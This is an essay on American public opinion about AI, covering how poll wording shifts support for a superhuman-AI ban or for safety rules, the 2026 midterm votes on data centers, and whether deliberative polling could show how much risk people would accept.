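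Mentioning China can also change which answer leads. In Public First's May 2024 poll, only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. But when the firm asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsibility. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Opinion may have shifted in the 19 months between the polls, but much of the difference is probably because Public First's question stated a drawback of caution and Fox's did not.

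### Agreement on rules and control

Support for regulation is much less sensitive to wording than support for a ban. When the AI Policy Institute described federal oversight in eight ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute's staff chose the descriptions, so it is useful to check the result against pollsters without a position on AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026 found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

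The same is true of human control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. The statement mentioned no drawbacks, and it is hard to think of a reason to disagree with it. AP-NORC's poll is better evidence because respondents rated human control alongside other goals. Roughly eight in ten Americans said the government should make it a high priority. Only about half thought promoting innovation was as important, according to Fortune.

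Americans agree less about who should write the rules. Gallup found that 97% wanted rules for AI safety and security, but 54% thought the government should create them and 53% thought companies should create them together (people could choose both). People can also want government rules without trusting the government to write them well. In January 2026, 63% of voters told Fox News that they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

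Mousicos noted that large majorities for regulation had not produced a federal law by the end of October 2026. A candidate who ignores a popular policy loses votes only if people care enough to vote on it, and the midterm elections gave some evidence of whether they cared that much about regulation.

### Did AI sway votes in the midterms?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports 40 wins out of 41. Both name Harwood, North Dakota, as the one exception.

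These votes are stronger evidence of what people want than a poll, because they had consequences. Nor were people simply voting yes, since in 13 of the measures a yes vote meant allowing a data center, and voters rejected all 13. But wording did matter, as the side favoring restrictions averaged 76% when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. The places that voted also weren't typical. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the measures were on the ballot because residents had gathered signatures against a project.

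Opposing a data center is also different from opposing superhuman AI. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and noise, which are complaints someone could have about an aluminum smelter. Lundry called it an affordability election in which data centers were the part that voters could see. According to Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued in a *Newsweek* webinar that wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw the data centers. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the ballots how much influence those anxieties had.

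Polls of midterm voters that seem to conflict on how much AI mattered can both be right, because an issue can be a major factor for most voters but decide very few votes. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed people after the election, said AI came last among the issues that drove their votes, at 1%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters.

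Party loyalty limited how much opposition to data centers changed votes. CBS found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and voted Republican anyway. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They may have won for other reasons, since Democrats also took control of Congress.

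Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records the magazine classed as boosting AI. We can't tell much from this about whether AI affected the vote without knowing what share of all Republicans in close races had such records. If 80% did, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to have them even if no voter cared about AI.

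The AI industry's money doesn't seem to have helped its candidates much. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by the industry's political funds lost. But it was a bad year for Republicans in general. Opposition to data centers probably helped some Democrats in close races. There is no good evidence that views about superhuman AI changed any result.

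### When economists and the public want different policies

Disagreement about policy doesn't always come from disagreement about what AI will do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them.

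Economists and the public still preferred different policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported all three.

Economists may know something about job guarantees that the public doesn't, such as their cost or their effect on other employers. If so, the disagreement is factual, and economists' views should carry extra weight. But economists also have unusually secure and well-paid work. Someone who could lose their livelihood may reasonably give security more weight than growth, and economics can't show that this is wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether members of the public who expect the same costs as economists still want the guarantee.

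### Reasons to follow public opinion

The most important argument for giving the public a say is consent. Nobody could opt out of a world with superhuman AI the way they can refuse an experimental drug. If building it might kill everyone, a handful of companies would be imposing that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Democracies usually let people vote, at least indirectly, on smaller shared risks such as nuclear power.

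Consent is harder to get than the argument implies. A majority can't consent for the minority, or Americans for Nigerians. Waiting also has downsides for people who haven't agreed to it. If superhuman AI would cure cancer, more people would die with each year of delay, and 58% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey considered ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop it. The need for consent therefore doesn't automatically favor a ban, but it does count against letting companies decide alone, because they would impose the downsides of their choice without asking anyone.

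Another argument is that being wrong about when superhuman AI will arrive doesn't make someone's preference about whether to build it mistaken. The public's timelines have been poor, and in the institute's survey 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. But someone can want it built only if humans can control it, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130.

This works for the principle but less well for policy. An immediate pause makes more sense if superhuman AI is three years away than if it is a century away, since a pause has drawbacks now. Voters who think it is imminent might support emergency measures that they would reject if they had better forecasts.

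The third argument is that experts have their own interests and disagree with one another. Many of the people who understand AI best earn their living from it, and Pew found that experts are far more optimistic about its effects than the public. According to Karger and colleagues, economists disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast it will arrive. A government that wanted to defer to experts would therefore still have to choose which ones.

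Disagreement among experts doesn't make the public right, however, just as a vote among drivers wouldn't help if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge will hold. There is also little sign that self-interest distorts every expert judgment, since people at AI companies gave much the same forecasts as economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Self-interest is a better reason to discount experts' views on which risks are worth taking than to discount their forecasts.

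### Reasons to be cautious

The public's limited knowledge of AI is a strong reason not to set technical rules by poll, but a weaker reason to ignore a simple preference, such as wanting humans to stay in control. Many Americans are unsure what AI can do today, let alone what a superhuman version might do. But voters rarely understand the details of tax law or nuclear deterrence either, and democracies still let them choose the governments that handle both.

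Answers can also be unstable. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, so a law based on the first might have looked out of date by the second. Such changes don't always mean that opinions are shallow, since people may have learned more about data centers in between. Support for a ban on sentient AI, by contrast, rose only gradually in the AIMS surveys between 2021 and 2024. Governments can reduce the risk of relying on unstable answers by acting on those that last through several waves and wordings. Support for safety rules does, but support for a ban doesn't.

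A more serious objection is that campaigners often choose the wording. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes when asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons or blackmail users. Those examples gave respondents specific dangers to worry about. The group also found that 76% thought companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release, but it didn't tell respondents what would count as proof or what people might lose by waiting.

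The alternatives a poll offered, and whether a pollster with no stake in the issue got a similar answer, are better reasons to trust or doubt it than who paid for it. The AI Policy Institute, for example, favors regulation but published the result that most damages the case for a ban. By these tests, there is good evidence that Americans want mandatory safety rules, but poor evidence that they want a prohibition whatever the alternative. When Quinnipiac offered four choices in September 2026, more people wanted companies to slow down than to stop.

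The last objection is that voters don't treat AI as a priority. Gizmodo reported a survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. If people won't give up anything else for a ban, politicians might reasonably infer that they don't want one very much.

However, people can care about an issue without making it a priority when they vote. Few people vote on aircraft safety, but they would object if a government abolished it. In the survey Gizmodo reported, AI had also risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. And priorities can change suddenly. Contributors to The Argument suggest that danger from AI stays theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives, and worry that it might take a crisis to change that. If the danger could be irreversible, waiting for voters to make it a priority could mean acting too late.

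### How much risk, and how much is too much

Many of these arguments conflate how likely superhuman AI is to cause a catastrophe with how large a chance of catastrophe would be worth taking. Experts should have more influence over the first question, which has a right answer even if nobody knows it. But the second depends on what people value, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

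Pollsters who only ask whether superhuman AI should be built can't tell whether respondents disagree about facts or about values. Suppose two voters would both accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits of superhuman AI. One believes the risk is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, and the other believes it is 0.1%. The first should oppose building it and the second should support it, even though they agree about how much risk is acceptable.

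If ten years of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, building now would bring the benefits ten years sooner but add four percentage points of risk. People with a fatal illness, for example, might reasonably accept that risk when healthy people wouldn't.

No technology is ever proven perfectly safe, so the most important number is the highest risk people would accept, and the phrase "until it is proven safe" leaves it out. Pollsters could ask for that number directly, and governments could compare the answers with experts' estimates. People find small probabilities difficult, as the 2018 forecasts suggest, so it might help to compare the risk with familiar ones. Pollsters would also need to say what people would gain and how long a delay would last.

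The division of labor between experts and the public isn't perfect. Experts' values can influence which dangers they study. People who distrust AI companies may also be right about a factual matter, since how safe an AI is depends partly on how careful its makers are. But the distinction gives a rough rule for using polls. A finding that 60% of people expect extinction would be weak evidence about whether it will happen, while a finding that 60% would refuse even a 1% risk of it would be relevant to what a government should allow.

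### Briefing people before asking them

Polling people after they have had a chance to learn about the subject would answer several of the objections. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the same questions again. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer people and lasts longer, and it ends with joint recommendations.

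Governments and companies have tried both deliberative polls and citizens' panels on AI. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The poll dealt mainly with how chatbots should behave. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it brought together 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI. The EU's negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape the law's main decisions.

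A cheaper method is to give people information without the discussion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, designed a questionnaire that explains proposals for regulating AI, and the new abilities and dangers that prompted them, before asking for opinions. It can reach many more people than an assembly, but respondents don't hear one another's objections and can't ask about anything the questionnaire leaves out.

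Wording is still a problem with both methods, because somebody has to write the briefing. A briefing that gave the researchers' 5% estimate without explaining how much they disagree could mislead people as badly as a loaded question. It would help if supporters and opponents of a ban approved the text together, and if a randomly assigned control group received no briefing. It would also help to question everyone again months later, since the effects of messages about AI can fade within weeks.

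The most useful poll on superhuman AI would offer the full range of policies, from no new rules to a permanent ban. Pollsters would tell respondents plainly that nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of such a system, and ask how much risk they would accept. If most people still chose standards over a ban, campaigners for prohibition would have to admit that most of the public disagreed with them. If support for a ban rose well above 21% once people learned that the standards might be impossible to meet, opponents of a ban could no longer dismiss that support as a product of loaded questions.
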